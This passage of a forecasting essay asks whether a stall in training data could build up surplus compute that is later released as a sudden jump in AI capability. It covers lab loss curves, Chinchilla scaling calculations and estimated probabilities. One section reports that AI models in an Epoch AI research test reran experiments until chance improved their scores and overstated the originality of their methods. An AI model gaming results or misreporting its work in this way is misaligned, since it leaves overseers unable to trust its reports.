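| November 2026 | unreleased model | 0.225 | 186.3 |

Anthropic and OpenAI used different test data, so only the shapes of their loss curves are comparable. Anthropic's loss fell by about 0.020 a year from Claude 1 to Mythos Preview. It then fell by 0.025 in the seven months to the November 2026 model, about twice the earlier rate. This comparison favors the recent period because it ends with a model that Anthropic hasn't released. Techkoll reports that METR also sees a faster fall in 2026, but a less clear one than at OpenAI. The contrast is partly due to the years before, when Anthropic's loss kept falling while OpenAI's was fairly flat.

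If coding agents, a newly public data method, or anything else that affected the whole industry equally had caused OpenAI's sevenfold acceleration, Anthropic should have gained about as much. Its change was modest, and a backlog inside one company explains the difference more easily.

Reinforcement learning can't fully explain Anthropic's progress either. Kaplan writes that scaling it up greatly improved capabilities but hardly changed the loss. The late arrival of reinforcement learning that nostalgebraist describes could therefore explain why Anthropic's index scores rose faster, but not why its loss fell faster in 2026, so something in pretraining must have improved too.

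More chips don't seem to have been the main reason. Sam McCandlish, another of the company's founders, says that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP each to train, often much less. That is under a fifth of what xAI used for Grok 4 a year earlier. Kaplan credits rapid progress in methods, but notes that experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning still need a lot of compute. Anthropic's record therefore gives little support to the idea that surplus chips suddenly went into larger training runs, although they could have gone into experiments or making data.

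### Was text the missing ingredient?

No published source shows that a lack of text caused OpenAI's flat period. Only the anonymous accounts of Orion name it as a cause, and nobody has released the training-set sizes that could confirm them. gw doesn't explain why the attempts at larger runs failed, so a text shortage may still have contributed.

Anthropic's curve is the best evidence against a text shortage as the main cause. Its loss fell from 0.295 in February 2024 to 0.250 in April 2026, while OpenAI's hardly moved for most of that time. Both companies can use the same public web, so a general shortage should have held back both, unless Anthropic had much better private data or had found a way around the problem earlier.

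A flat curve also has ordinary explanations. OpenAI was getting better returns from reinforcement learning, so it had less reason to pay for a stronger base model. Laboratories can also build several products on similar pretraining. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet have the same loss, yet they are more than 10 points apart on Anthropic's index.

On the available evidence, the 2026 episode therefore fails the first condition. It meets the second only in the weak form, because OpenAI's chips had other valuable work while pretraining stalled. The third is doubtful because Pachocki and gw both describe years of accumulated research, and neither mentions a new source of training data. The episode fits the fourth best, since OpenAI used its improvements to release five groups of models within nine months, each better than the last.

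## How large and how sudden would the jump be?

The size of the jump depends on how much better a model a laboratory could train if it had all the text it wanted, and its suddenness depends on how long the laboratory needs to turn the new method into a finished model. Hoffmann and colleagues' loss formula gives a rough estimate of the size, but the estimate varies a great deal with the formula's constants.

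### A hundred times the compute, with and without new text

Suppose a lab trains a model with a trillion parameters on 100 trillion tokens, a plausible figure for all the distinct, usable human text. Training takes 6×10^26 FLOP by the approximation C ≈ 6ND, about a fifth more than Grok 4's training took. The lab's compute then grows 2.5-fold a year, reaching 100 times its original level in about five years.

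If it finds no new text, it can put all the extra compute into a model with 100 trillion parameters. If it has plenty of text, it can make both the model and the text ten times larger, for 10 trillion parameters and a quadrillion tokens. Besiroglu and colleagues give the corrected constants more precisely as A = 482.01, α = 0.3478, B = 2085.43 and β = 0.3658. The loss above the floor E is then:

Text fixed: 482.01/(10^14)^0.3478 + 2085.43/(10^14)^0.3658 = 0.0065 + 0.0158 = 0.0223

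Text growing: 482.01/(10^13)^0.3478 + 2085.43/(10^15)^0.3658 = 0.0145 + 0.0068 = 0.0213

The gap is only 0.001. An unlocking method that produced text exactly as good as human writing would close this gap and gain nothing more. With the constants that Hoffmann and colleagues published (A = 406.4, α = 0.34, B = 410.7 and β = 0.28), the gap is 0.015.

For each gap, the table shows how many times more compute the laboratory would need to reach the same loss with fixed text than with growing text. The last column shows how long compute takes to grow by that factor if it increases 2.5-fold a year.

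| Constants | Loss above E, text fixed | Loss above E, text growing | Gap | Worth in compute | Worth in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published in 2022 | 0.0564 | 0.0414 | 0.0151 | 7.8 times | 2.2 years |
| Published, before rounding | 0.0494 | 0.0377 | 0.0117 | 5.8 times | 1.9 years |
| Corrected | 0.0223 | 0.0213 | 0.0010 | 1.3 times | 3 months |
| Corrected, starting from 5 trillion parameters | 0.0195 | 0.0151 | 0.0044 | 4.2 times | 19 months |

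The compute column compares the 100-fold budget with the smaller budget that would give the same performance if model size and the amount of training text grew together. The times are somewhat too long because they leave out improvements in training methods. If better methods add another factor of 1.6 a year, each of these times becomes about a third shorter.

The last row shows that the size of the jump also depends on the starting point. A laboratory with a trillion parameters and 100 trillion tokens has 100 tokens per parameter, five times the usual 20, so it can enlarge its model considerably before it runs short of text. If it started at the usual ratio, it would run short sooner and gain more from a new source of text.

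The gap could also be larger than in the example, even with text of human quality. Under the corrected constants, the best use of the larger budget would be about 27 trillion parameters and 370 trillion tokens, which would widen the gap from 0.001 to about 0.002.

### Why the answer depends so much on the constants

The gap is a small difference between two larger reductions in loss. Ten times more text lowers the loss by 0.0235 under the published constants but by only 0.0090 under the corrected ones. Without new text, the laboratory makes its model ten times larger still, which lowers the loss by about 0.008 under either set. Under the corrected constants, the larger model therefore makes up for nearly all of the missing text.

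The two fits differ on the value of more text because they put the floor in different places. At 100 billion tokens, well within the range of the experiments, the floor and the text penalty add up to 2.03 under the published constants and 2.01 under the corrected ones. But the published floor is 1.69 and the corrected one is 1.82, so under the published constants further text could remove much more of the remaining loss.

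The corrected constants are the better guide because they match the experiments more closely and imply about 20 tokens per parameter, as do the other two methods in the 2022 paper. The published constants imply about 70, a ratio Hoffmann and colleagues didn't use to train Chinchilla. Part of the error came from rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which accounts for 0.003 of the gap. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) also supports the original advice on balancing model size with the amount of training text.

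Still, the corrected fit can't establish a gap as small as 0.001. Besiroglu and colleagues recovered the losses from the colours of points on a chart, so each loss is accurate only to within about 0.01. Their standard error for β is 0.02. Changing β by that much would change the text penalty at 100 trillion tokens by a factor of 1.9 if B stayed the same, though in practice B would also shift and cancel some of the change.

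Errors like these grow with distance from the data. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) explains that uncertainty about an exponent makes a forecast less certain the further it goes beyond the trial runs, and that uncertainty about the floor adds to the forecast's uncertainty.

In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) fitted the usual formula to four published sets of training runs, including the one Besiroglu and colleagues had reconstructed. They then looked for other constants that matched the same runs at least as well. At 300 times the compute of the largest run, the fits' estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of 14 to 146. The worked example extrapolates more than a million times beyond the largest run used to fit its constants.

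So we can't tell from the formula whether the release would be worth a few months or a couple of years. But if the new text is no better than human writing, the formula makes a release worth ten years look very unlikely.

### What a small difference in loss is worth

A gap of 0.015 can reflect a large difference on a few tokens, because loss is an average over every token and most tokens are easy for any good model. If the whole gap came from one token in a hundred, the better model would give each of those tokens about 4.5 times the probability that the other model does. If those were the tokens where a proof or a program usually goes wrong, the difference would be obvious to users. A gap of 0.001 concentrated in the same tokens would raise their probabilities by only about 10%.

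At the rates Cotra and Denain report, OpenAI's loss took about eight months to fall by 0.015 before 2026 and about five weeks afterwards. OpenAI measures loss on its own code, so a fall of the same size may mean something different on ordinary text.

Nobody can reliably predict abilities from loss. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a loss between 0.68 and 0.70 on OpenAI's test, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). OpenAI's unreleased model had reached 0.732, so a further fall of 0.015 would cover a third to half of the remaining distance. But Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss.

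The gap also leaves out the compute needed to run the model. The laboratory's model would have 100 trillion parameters with fixed text but only 10 trillion with growing text, so generating each token would take about a tenth of the compute. The laboratory could use the freed compute to serve more customers, let the model reason for longer, or give it more attempts in reinforcement learning. Under the corrected constants, this reduction in compute may be worth more than the improvement in loss.

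Finally, the example covers only methods that supply text for pretraining. Reinforcement learning adds abilities that hardly show up in the loss, so a breakthrough in self-play or training environments could cause a much larger jump than the formula suggests. The jump to o1, for example, came with no change in reported loss.

### From a discovery to a finished model

A new method has to go through several steps before it affects a frontier model, and surplus chips speed up some of them much more than others. In the table, only the time for the main training run comes from outside estimates, which gw cites. The other times are guesses, because laboratories don't publish them.

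| Step | Rough time | What surplus compute does |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery in small experiments | unpredictable | allows more experiments at once, but doesn't supply the idea |
| Validation at larger scales | 1 to 3 months | shortens the trial runs, but not the analysis between them |
| Generating the data | days to 2 months | shortens it almost in proportion |
| Main training run | 3 to 4 months | mostly allows a larger run |
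| Post-training and testing | 1 to 3 months | allows more attempts at once, but not many more rounds |

Validation means repeating the experiment at increasing scales, because a method that works at a small scale can fail at a larger one. If the full run would take 100 days on all the laboratory's chips, trials with 1% and 10% of the run's compute would take one day and ten days on the same chips. The laboratory would spend much of the remaining time working out why a trial fell short, fixing the problem and trying again.

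In the worked example, the laboratory needs 900 trillion new tokens. A generator with a trillion parameters would use about 1.8×10^27 FLOP to write them, or 3% of the compute for the main run. At the same efficiency, that would take about three days. If the laboratory had to discard nine of every ten tokens, it would take a month. A stock of chips helps most with this kind of generation, provided that a program can check the output. Extra chips would help much less with a method that needed experts to build tasks or check answers.

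Part of the main training run is hard to shorten, because a model has to finish one update before it can start the next. If each update used 100 million tokens, a quadrillion tokens would take 10 million updates, or 116 days at one update a second. Extra chips can process more tokens in each update, but beyond a certain point the extra tokens improve the update very little.

Reinforcement learning has a similar limit. If a model needs ten hours to attempt a task, a laboratory that finishes each round of attempts before starting the next can run only about 70 rounds a month. More chips allow more attempts in each round, but they can't make the attempts finish sooner.

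These steps take five months to a year in total, from a successful small experiment to a release. A laboratory could save time by overlapping them or by training an existing model further on the new data. It could also release a smaller model first, but training that model would use less of the stored compute, so the jump would come in stages.

At the low end of the estimates, the laboratory would gain three months of progress after at least five months of work. Outsiders would probably not notice, since the improvement would look like an ordinary new model. At the high end, the laboratory would gain 2.2 years of progress on top of the usual year. Making about three years of progress in one year would be fast, but it would not happen overnight.

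### What could make it sharper

The best argument for a more abrupt jump is that a method may fail completely until models are good enough to use it. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) gives the example of reinforcement learning, which started to work for language models partly because the models had become good enough to earn some reward by themselves.

If a model succeeds at a task with probability p, its chance of at least one success in 64 attempts is

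1 − (1 − p)^64

This is 0.6% when p is 0.01%, 6% when p is 0.1%, 47% when p is 1%, and almost 100% when p is 10%. A task can therefore go from useless to useful for training while the model is still bad at it. Long tasks make the change sharper. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time finishes a 20-step task 12% of the time. At 95% per step, it finishes 36% of the time.

A method that feeds on its own results could have a stronger threshold. Suppose that one round of generated data brings a gain g, and that each later round brings r times as much as the one before. If r is less than one, the total gain is

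g + gr + gr² + … = g/(1 − r)

If each gain is r times the one before, the total is twice the first gain when r is 0.5, ten times when r is 0.9, and a hundred times when r is 0.99. If r reaches one, the gains continue until something else limits them, such as the reliability of the checker. AlphaGo Zero was close to this case for a while. In mathematics or programming, r might rise slowly for years as models improve, and the total would still rise sharply as r approached one.

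Published self-play with language models is nowhere near that point, though larger models might have a higher r.

Going by the worked example, the rapid 100-fold rise in effective compute that some people expect from a new method would be difficult to reach. The largest gap in the example is worth 7.8 times the compute. If the laboratory also stopped all its experiments and moved those chips to the final run, it could gain another factor of ten, going by OpenAI's 2024 spending, for a total of 78. With the corrected constants, the total is between 13 and 42, and most of it comes from moving the chips. A 100-fold rise would need either a large stock of idle chips or training data much better than human writing.

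A jump can also look more sudden to outsiders than to the people working on it. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) describes how the start-up matched the base model of DeepSeek-V4-Pro with about a fiftieth of the compute, for roughly $500,000. Magic then scaled up the run tenfold and did better than every public open-weight base model at predicting text. Outsiders learned of these results in one announcement, but Magic says the efficiency came from gains that compounded over time.

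Something similar happened in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small model to a fixed loss as quickly as possible, which Gundlach studied in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*. The contest also has a track for medium-sized models, where most of the improvement came in essentially one step, when contestants applied methods that others had gradually worked out on the small model. This supports the idea that a laboratory could store up improvements and release them together, although the larger model was still tiny.

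### Worse versions usually come first

In 2018 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argued that before anyone builds an extremely capable AI system, someone will probably build a slightly worse one, because many people are trying and a worse system is easier to build. If the worse system is already useful, companies adopt it, and the better one then improves on that system instead of starting from nothing.

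For data, this means a sudden jump requires a very good method to appear before a mediocre one, but mediocre methods came first. Developers repeat text, rewrite it with small models, and train on large collections of tasks. Each method has limits, but together they already provide part of the gain that a breakthrough would otherwise bring.

Suppose that, in the worked example, partial methods have made 100 trillion tokens of human text as useful as 300 trillion by the time of the breakthrough. The gap then falls from 0.015 to 0.005 under the published constants, and disappears under the corrected ones because 300 trillion tokens is close to the ideal amount for that budget. Four passes over the original text would have a similar effect, if such a large model could repeat the text without overfitting.

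Thresholds don't necessarily prevent gradual change. Tasks differ in difficulty, so models cross the threshold for easy tasks years before the one for hard tasks. Labs can start using a method where it already works, as they did with reinforcement learning in mathematics and programming. A sudden change would require many valuable tasks to have similar thresholds, or one general skill that made them all possible.

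Methods that help only in very large runs are a better reason to expect a surprise. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that much of the measured efficiency gain may come from a handful of such methods. But Davidson thinks AI companies probably measure their algorithmic progress every few months. A company that keeps testing at larger scales should see a method's benefit growing before it commits a full frontier run to it, unless its larger runs keep failing.

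A large, sudden release is less likely if methods spread between laboratories. When researchers change jobs and competitors copy each other, no laboratory has to discover every part of a breakthrough alone, and each part gets used soon after someone finds it. But once a laboratory has a much better method, copying doesn't make the jump at the frontier smaller and only helps the others catch up. For example, nostalgebraist dates Anthropic's acceleration about a year after OpenAI's.

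### How quickly training data has improved

Patel and Han's September 2026 experiment is the best evidence on how quickly better data has arrived in the past. They found a 12-fold gain from better data, or about 1.51-fold a year, and a 3.7-fold gain from better models and training methods, or 1.24-fold a year.

Patel and Han estimate that using the newest data and the newest recipe together raised efficiency by only 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over the six years, whereas multiplying the two separate gains would give 44-fold. Progress was also uneven. The Pile, a well-known collection of text from many sources, did worse on their tests than the 2019 collection.

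At 1.51-fold a year, a 7.8-fold gain in efficiency would take five years, a 4.2-fold gain three and a half years, and a 1.3-fold gain about seven months. An unlocking method that delivered the 7.8-fold gain within a year would therefore improve data about five times as fast as usual. The comparison is rough, because Patel and Han measured benchmark scores and the worked example uses loss.

Gundlach found that training methods improved at a similar pace in the speedrun, where the data stays the same. The compute needed to reach the target loss fell about 1.6-fold a year from 2019 to 2026. In the medium track, the great majority of records beat the previous one by a modest factor. Gundlach thinks this supports the view that a few great algorithms bring much of the progress, which would allow an occasional large step.

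Gundlach also doubts that better text explains as much of the gain in training efficiency as people claim. GPT-2's developers repeated a small dataset many times, so part of the later gain came from using more text and repeating it less. He guesses that, with the amount of text held fixed, better text made training two to four times as efficient over that period.

These measurements suggest gradual progress, but they can't rule out a sudden jump. Patel and Han used one collection a year, so a sudden improvement within a year would look the same as a gradual one. Most of the collections were also different selections from the same web pages, and the gains from better selection are bound to slow as developers run out of pages to choose from.

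## How likely is the whole sequence?

The scenario happens only if all four of its conditions hold, so its probability is a product:

P(stall) × P(surplus, given a stall) × P(method, given both) × P(speed, given all three)

Stall means that the supply of good human text stops growing and nothing gradually replaces it. Surplus means that companies keep building compute without finding an equally good use for it. Method means that someone discovers an unlocking method, and speed means that it works at full scale soon afterwards.

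The table gives two sets of invented numbers, one cautious and one generous, for the period up to the end of 2030. They are illustrations, not forecasts. The last column uses the cautious set but replaces one number at a time with its generous counterpart.

| Condition | Cautious illustration | Generous illustration | Cautious total after changing only this number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stall | 15% | 50% | 1.2% |
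| Surplus | 30% | 60% | 0.7% |
| Method | 40% | 70% | 0.6% |
| Speed | 20% | 50% | 0.9% |
| All four | 0.36% | 10.5% | |

Someone who thinks each condition is at least as likely as not still gets a total of only about one in ten. That is 29 times the cautious total, and disagreement about the stall accounts for more of the gap than disagreement about any other condition. Even if somebody were certain to find a method, the cautious total would rise only to 0.9%.

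Events in 2026 support the cautious estimates for the stall and the surplus. Pretraining loss fell at both OpenAI and Anthropic, and reinforcement learning gave laboratories a good use for their chips. Raschka concluded from OpenAI's figures alone that pretraining isn't plateauing. Combining the cautious estimates for those two conditions with generous ones for the other two gives a 1.6% chance of the whole sequence, so a few per cent seems a reasonable upper estimate. Several years of progress within a few months is even less likely, since the largest gap in the loss calculations was equivalent to only 2.2 years.

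### How a long stall changes the other odds

The conditions affect each other. If a company's compute grows 2.5-fold a year, it grows about sixfold during a two-year stall and 39-fold during a four-year one, so a method discovered later can be run on more chips. A long stall also draws more researchers to the problem. With a constant 10% chance of success each year, they would have a 34% chance of finding a method within four years. If extra effort raised the yearly chance from 10% in the first year to 15%, 20% and 25% in the next three, the four-year chance would be 54%.

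But investors have to keep paying for the build-up throughout. If there were a 20% chance of them cutting spending in each disappointing year, the build-up would have only a 41% chance of lasting four years.

A stall is also evidence about the problem itself. If good training data is easy to make, laboratories will probably make it before progress slows, so a long stall suggests that it is hard. Suppose that the two possibilities start out equally likely, again with invented numbers:

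| | Stall | Surplus | Method | Speed | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good data is hard to make | 60% | 60% | 20% | 20% | 1.4% |
| Good data is easy to make | 10% | 30% | 90% | 60% | 1.6% |

The correct total is the average of the last column, 1.5%. Averaging each condition first and then multiplying gives 3.5%, which is more than twice as high. That figure is wrong because the average chance of finding a method, 55%, no longer applies after a stall. A stall with surplus chips would raise the probability that good data is hard to make from 50% to 92%, and the chance of finding a method would fall to about 25%. Extra effort during the stall would raise that chance somewhat.

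### How often technologies jump

The best-known count of sudden jumps in technology is AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, extended until 2020). AI Impacts measured each jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. For example, if a record had been rising by 2 units a year and then rose by 200 units in five years, it made 100 years of progress in five, which counts as a jump of 95 years.

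Researchers examined 38 trends in about 21 areas, such as bridge spans, explosives and the speed of crossing the Atlantic. Twenty of the trends had at least one sudden jump equal to ten or more years of progress at the earlier rate, and 15 had one equal to at least a century. In 12 trends, or 32%, a jump of a century or more also broke clearly with the earlier trend. Ten events, including the first nuclear weapons, caused all of these jumps.

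The 32% is a poor estimate of the chance of a jump in AI. The researchers looked for technologies that seemed likely to have jumped, so the sample is probably heavily skewed towards large jumps (AI Impacts, 2019). Many of the trends also cover centuries. On average, each had 0.001 clear large jumps a year, or about a 0.5% chance of one over five years.

That rate is for jumps of at least a century, but the scenario needs a much smaller one. A gain of two years would be too small for AI Impacts to count, as would the 15 months that came with o1. Small jumps are presumably more common. Neither of the study's two AI trends had a jump of even ten years. These were the rating of the best chess program from 1984 to 2018 and error in image recognition up to 2012, when the neural network AlexNet won a major competition and convinced many researchers of the value of deep learning. The image trend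 had only two earlier years for comparison.

Jumps of a century or more occurred in 11 of the 16 trends in a single feature of a product, such as a ship's size, but in none of the six trends that came closer to measuring what a product is for. Six trends is a small sample, but the difference is a reason not to assume that a sudden fall in pretraining loss would make models more useful just as suddenly.

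*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) examines what caused the clearest jumps. Transatlantic flight is the closest to this scenario. Aeroplanes improved for years without affecting the speed record for crossing the ocean, because none could fly the roughly 1,600 miles without stopping. When one did in 1919, it averaged about four times the speed of the fastest liners. Nuclear weapons combined newly discovered physics with enormous spending and a chain reaction that needs a minimum mass of material.

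High-temperature superconductors followed a pattern that Grace considers common, in which a jump begins a period of faster progress. The record temperature rose by 0.41 degrees a year before the jump and by 5.7 degrees a year after it. Reasoning models resemble this case, with a modest immediate gain and a steeper trend afterwards.

### What forecasters expect

Forecasters disagree about whether scarce data will slow progress, and for how long.

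One reason to expect a slowdown of several years is that human text could run short before a replacement is ready. Spending on training determines when text runs short, but new ideas take an unpredictable time to develop. Images, video and many kinds of synthetic data improve a model less than the same amount of good human text. If models then improve more slowly, investors have less reason to pay for larger training runs, which slows progress further.

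In Transformer's July 2026 article *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, Tom Reed, a former researcher at the AI policy institute GovAI, gives a different reason. He argues that much of the data needed to automate AI research doesn't exist yet, because running a huge computing cluster or choosing a promising experiment takes experience that people have never written down. Reed imagines every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wearing a camera and narrating their work. He suspects that collecting enough data to begin would take months, that the first attempt would fail, and that learning to use such data would take longer still.

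Peter McIntyre runs Trajectory Labs, which builds training environments for frontier laboratories. He says experts are scarce, with "only so many top red teamers" (people who attack systems to find their weaknesses) available to hire. Dwarkesh Patel, who ran the data experiment with Han, expects models to need enormous numbers of recorded expert performances in every field. These arguments make a slowdown more likely but a sudden recovery less likely, because companies can collect expert experience only gradually.

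Others think companies will overcome the shortage by paying for more data. They believe that plenty of useful data remains, that the main obstacle is the cost of getting it, and that the leading laboratories will run short of compute first. Transformer reports that AI companies now spend billions of dollars a year on outside data, and that some people guess they use another 20% of their compute to generate data. Tom Davidson told the magazine that "the market economy will find a way." McIntyre says that building environments too quickly produces "slop", which suggests that this approach has limits. But steady purchases could still prevent a stall, leaving no stored-up progress to release.

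Davidson also expects a new method to work quickly. He argues that much more efficient learning must be possible, because people manage it. A teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, far less practice than the self-driving company Waymo needed for its cars. An algorithm that learned many digital skills this efficiently might need only a small amount of human data to learn others. Critics reply that skills learned in digital environments may not carry over to the physical world.

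A past example supports the optimists. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post, examines the length of tasks models can complete, measured by the time a person would need. That length used to grow three- to fourfold a year, about as fast as compute. It then doubled every 3.5 months for two years, which the post attributes to reinforcement learning. It grew more than 100-fold in that time instead of about 12-fold, a gain worth roughly two extra years of progress at the old rate, while compute costs grew no faster than before. But the gain took two years to arrive, and the post's best guess was that progress would slow in 2026 or 2027.

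None of these groups predicts the whole sequence. Most people who expect a long slowdown also expect a slow recovery, while those who think spending will sustain progress expect no stall. A method that needed as little compute as reinforcement learning did in its first years wouldn't require stockpiled chips.

### Could AI systems find the method themselves?

Automated AI researchers could make both the discovery and its rapid development more likely. But they could also use the surplus chips, since each copy needs compute to run and more for its experiments. If automated research worked well, companies would have no reason to leave chips poorly used while waiting for a better source of data.

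In the post that published OpenAI's losses, Pachocki suggested that an "avalanche" of fundamental advances in pretraining could conceivably come as soon as 2027, overfeed.news reports. He based this on an analogy with OpenAI's sudden run of mathematical results. The company had been giving its models unsolved problems for more than a year before those results, according to the Chinese news report *OpenAI首席科学家称深度学习研究或于2027年前后出现「雪崩式」加速* (Huxiu, 2026).

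One weakness of the analogy is that a computer can check a finished proof, whereas a new pretraining method has to be tested in experiments, and some methods show their benefits only in very large ones. The doubling of research speed that Davidson attributes to AI labour happened without a shortage of compute. He takes this as evidence against the strictest theories of a compute limit on research, but still finds it plausible that the limit will appear later.

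In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) describe Epoch AI's direct test of whether AI models can invent a training method. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each got 3,000 hours of chip time, without internet access, to invent a post-training method that would beat a strong existing one. Epoch AI compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recent human invention in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the paper that introduced it. The comparison is relevant here because that method is itself a new way of producing training signal.

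GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, apparently by copying older methods. Its version also slowed training, and the figure fell to 15% after Epoch AI adjusted for that and excluded gains from outside the task's rules. Fable 5's method brought no improvement. Both models reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced better scores, and both overstated how original their methods were in their write-ups. A laboratory that relied on such reports would have to check each one, which would use up some of the time that automation saved.

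The training data of two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, probably included the human method. Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding it, but still fell short of the original. Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild it but stopped after several failed experiments. The models therefore had difficulty putting an idea into practice even when they didn't have to come up with it.

This test doesn't refute Pachocki's forecast. It covers a single post-training problem with a budget of thousands of dollars, far less than a laboratory could spend. The models were also weaker than the one he had in mind. OpenAI's run of mathematical results began at a loss of about 0.76, while GPT-5.6 Sol has a loss of 0.828 and GPT-6 Astra 0.783. If training research has a similar threshold, none of OpenAI's models in the test had reached it. Owen and Bye themselves call recent progress exceptionally fast.

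METR ran a related test on the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small model quickly. The Decoder reports that people had made training 33 times faster in 82 steps, or about 4% per step on average. Two of the most active contributors said they spent most of their time on ideas that didn't work. METR gave six AI models up to $10,000 to improve on the record from March 2026, and they made only small contributions. However, large gains are hard to find in a program that is already highly tuned, so the test is weak evidence about the models' chances with a less explored kind of training data.

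Models are better at carrying out research than at choosing its direction. In October 2026, OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, according to Huxiu. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.6 Sol post-trained a smaller model on its own from a rather vague instruction, and that Anthropic says Claude can handle the incremental work between major changes of approach. The British government's AI Security Institute notes in its *Technical primer*, published in late November, that people still set research priorities and judge which ideas to pursue.

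Much of the work between a small experiment and a frontier run is fixing, tuning and testing. Current models could speed up that work before they can reliably invent the method itself, so they make a quick scale-up more likely to a greater degree than they make the discovery more likely. Reed expects that even a very good automated researcher would still be weakest at inventing new approaches.

### Signs to watch

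The observations below would change the estimate, and some of them depend on information that only laboratories have.

| Condition | Would raise the estimate | Would lower it |
|---|---|---|
| Stall | Loss stops falling at several laboratories at once, on prose as well as code | Loss keeps falling while laboratories buy or generate more data each year |
| Surplus | Chip orders keep growing although models improve more slowly than before for two years or more | Companies cut their orders, or customers and reinforcement learning keep the new chips profitably busy |
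| Method | A model keeps improving over many rounds of its own text or problems, without help from a stronger one | Self-play levels off in frontier models as it does in small ones |
| Speed | A laboratory repeats a small result at 100 times the scale within weeks | Each increase in scale takes months of repairs or a large amount of expert work |

A flat loss curve at one company is weak evidence of a stall, as OpenAI's flat period showed. For discovery by AI, the most useful evidence would come from repeating Epoch AI's test with a current model and a human method too recent to be in its training data. If the model matched the human gain, that would be a reason to raise the estimates for both method and speed.

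Developers could also create an overhang by adopting the limits on loss that Pachocki proposes, which would last until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour better. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, support such a limit but would prefer to restrict research as well. They warn that companies would otherwise go on discovering better methods without using them. If the limit then ended, or one company broke it, a company could use those methods to catch up very quickly, perhaps to nearly the level it would have reached without the limit.

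Under such a limit, a flat curve would no longer be a sign that text had run short. Outsiders would need to know how much better each company's models could be if it used the methods it was holding back.
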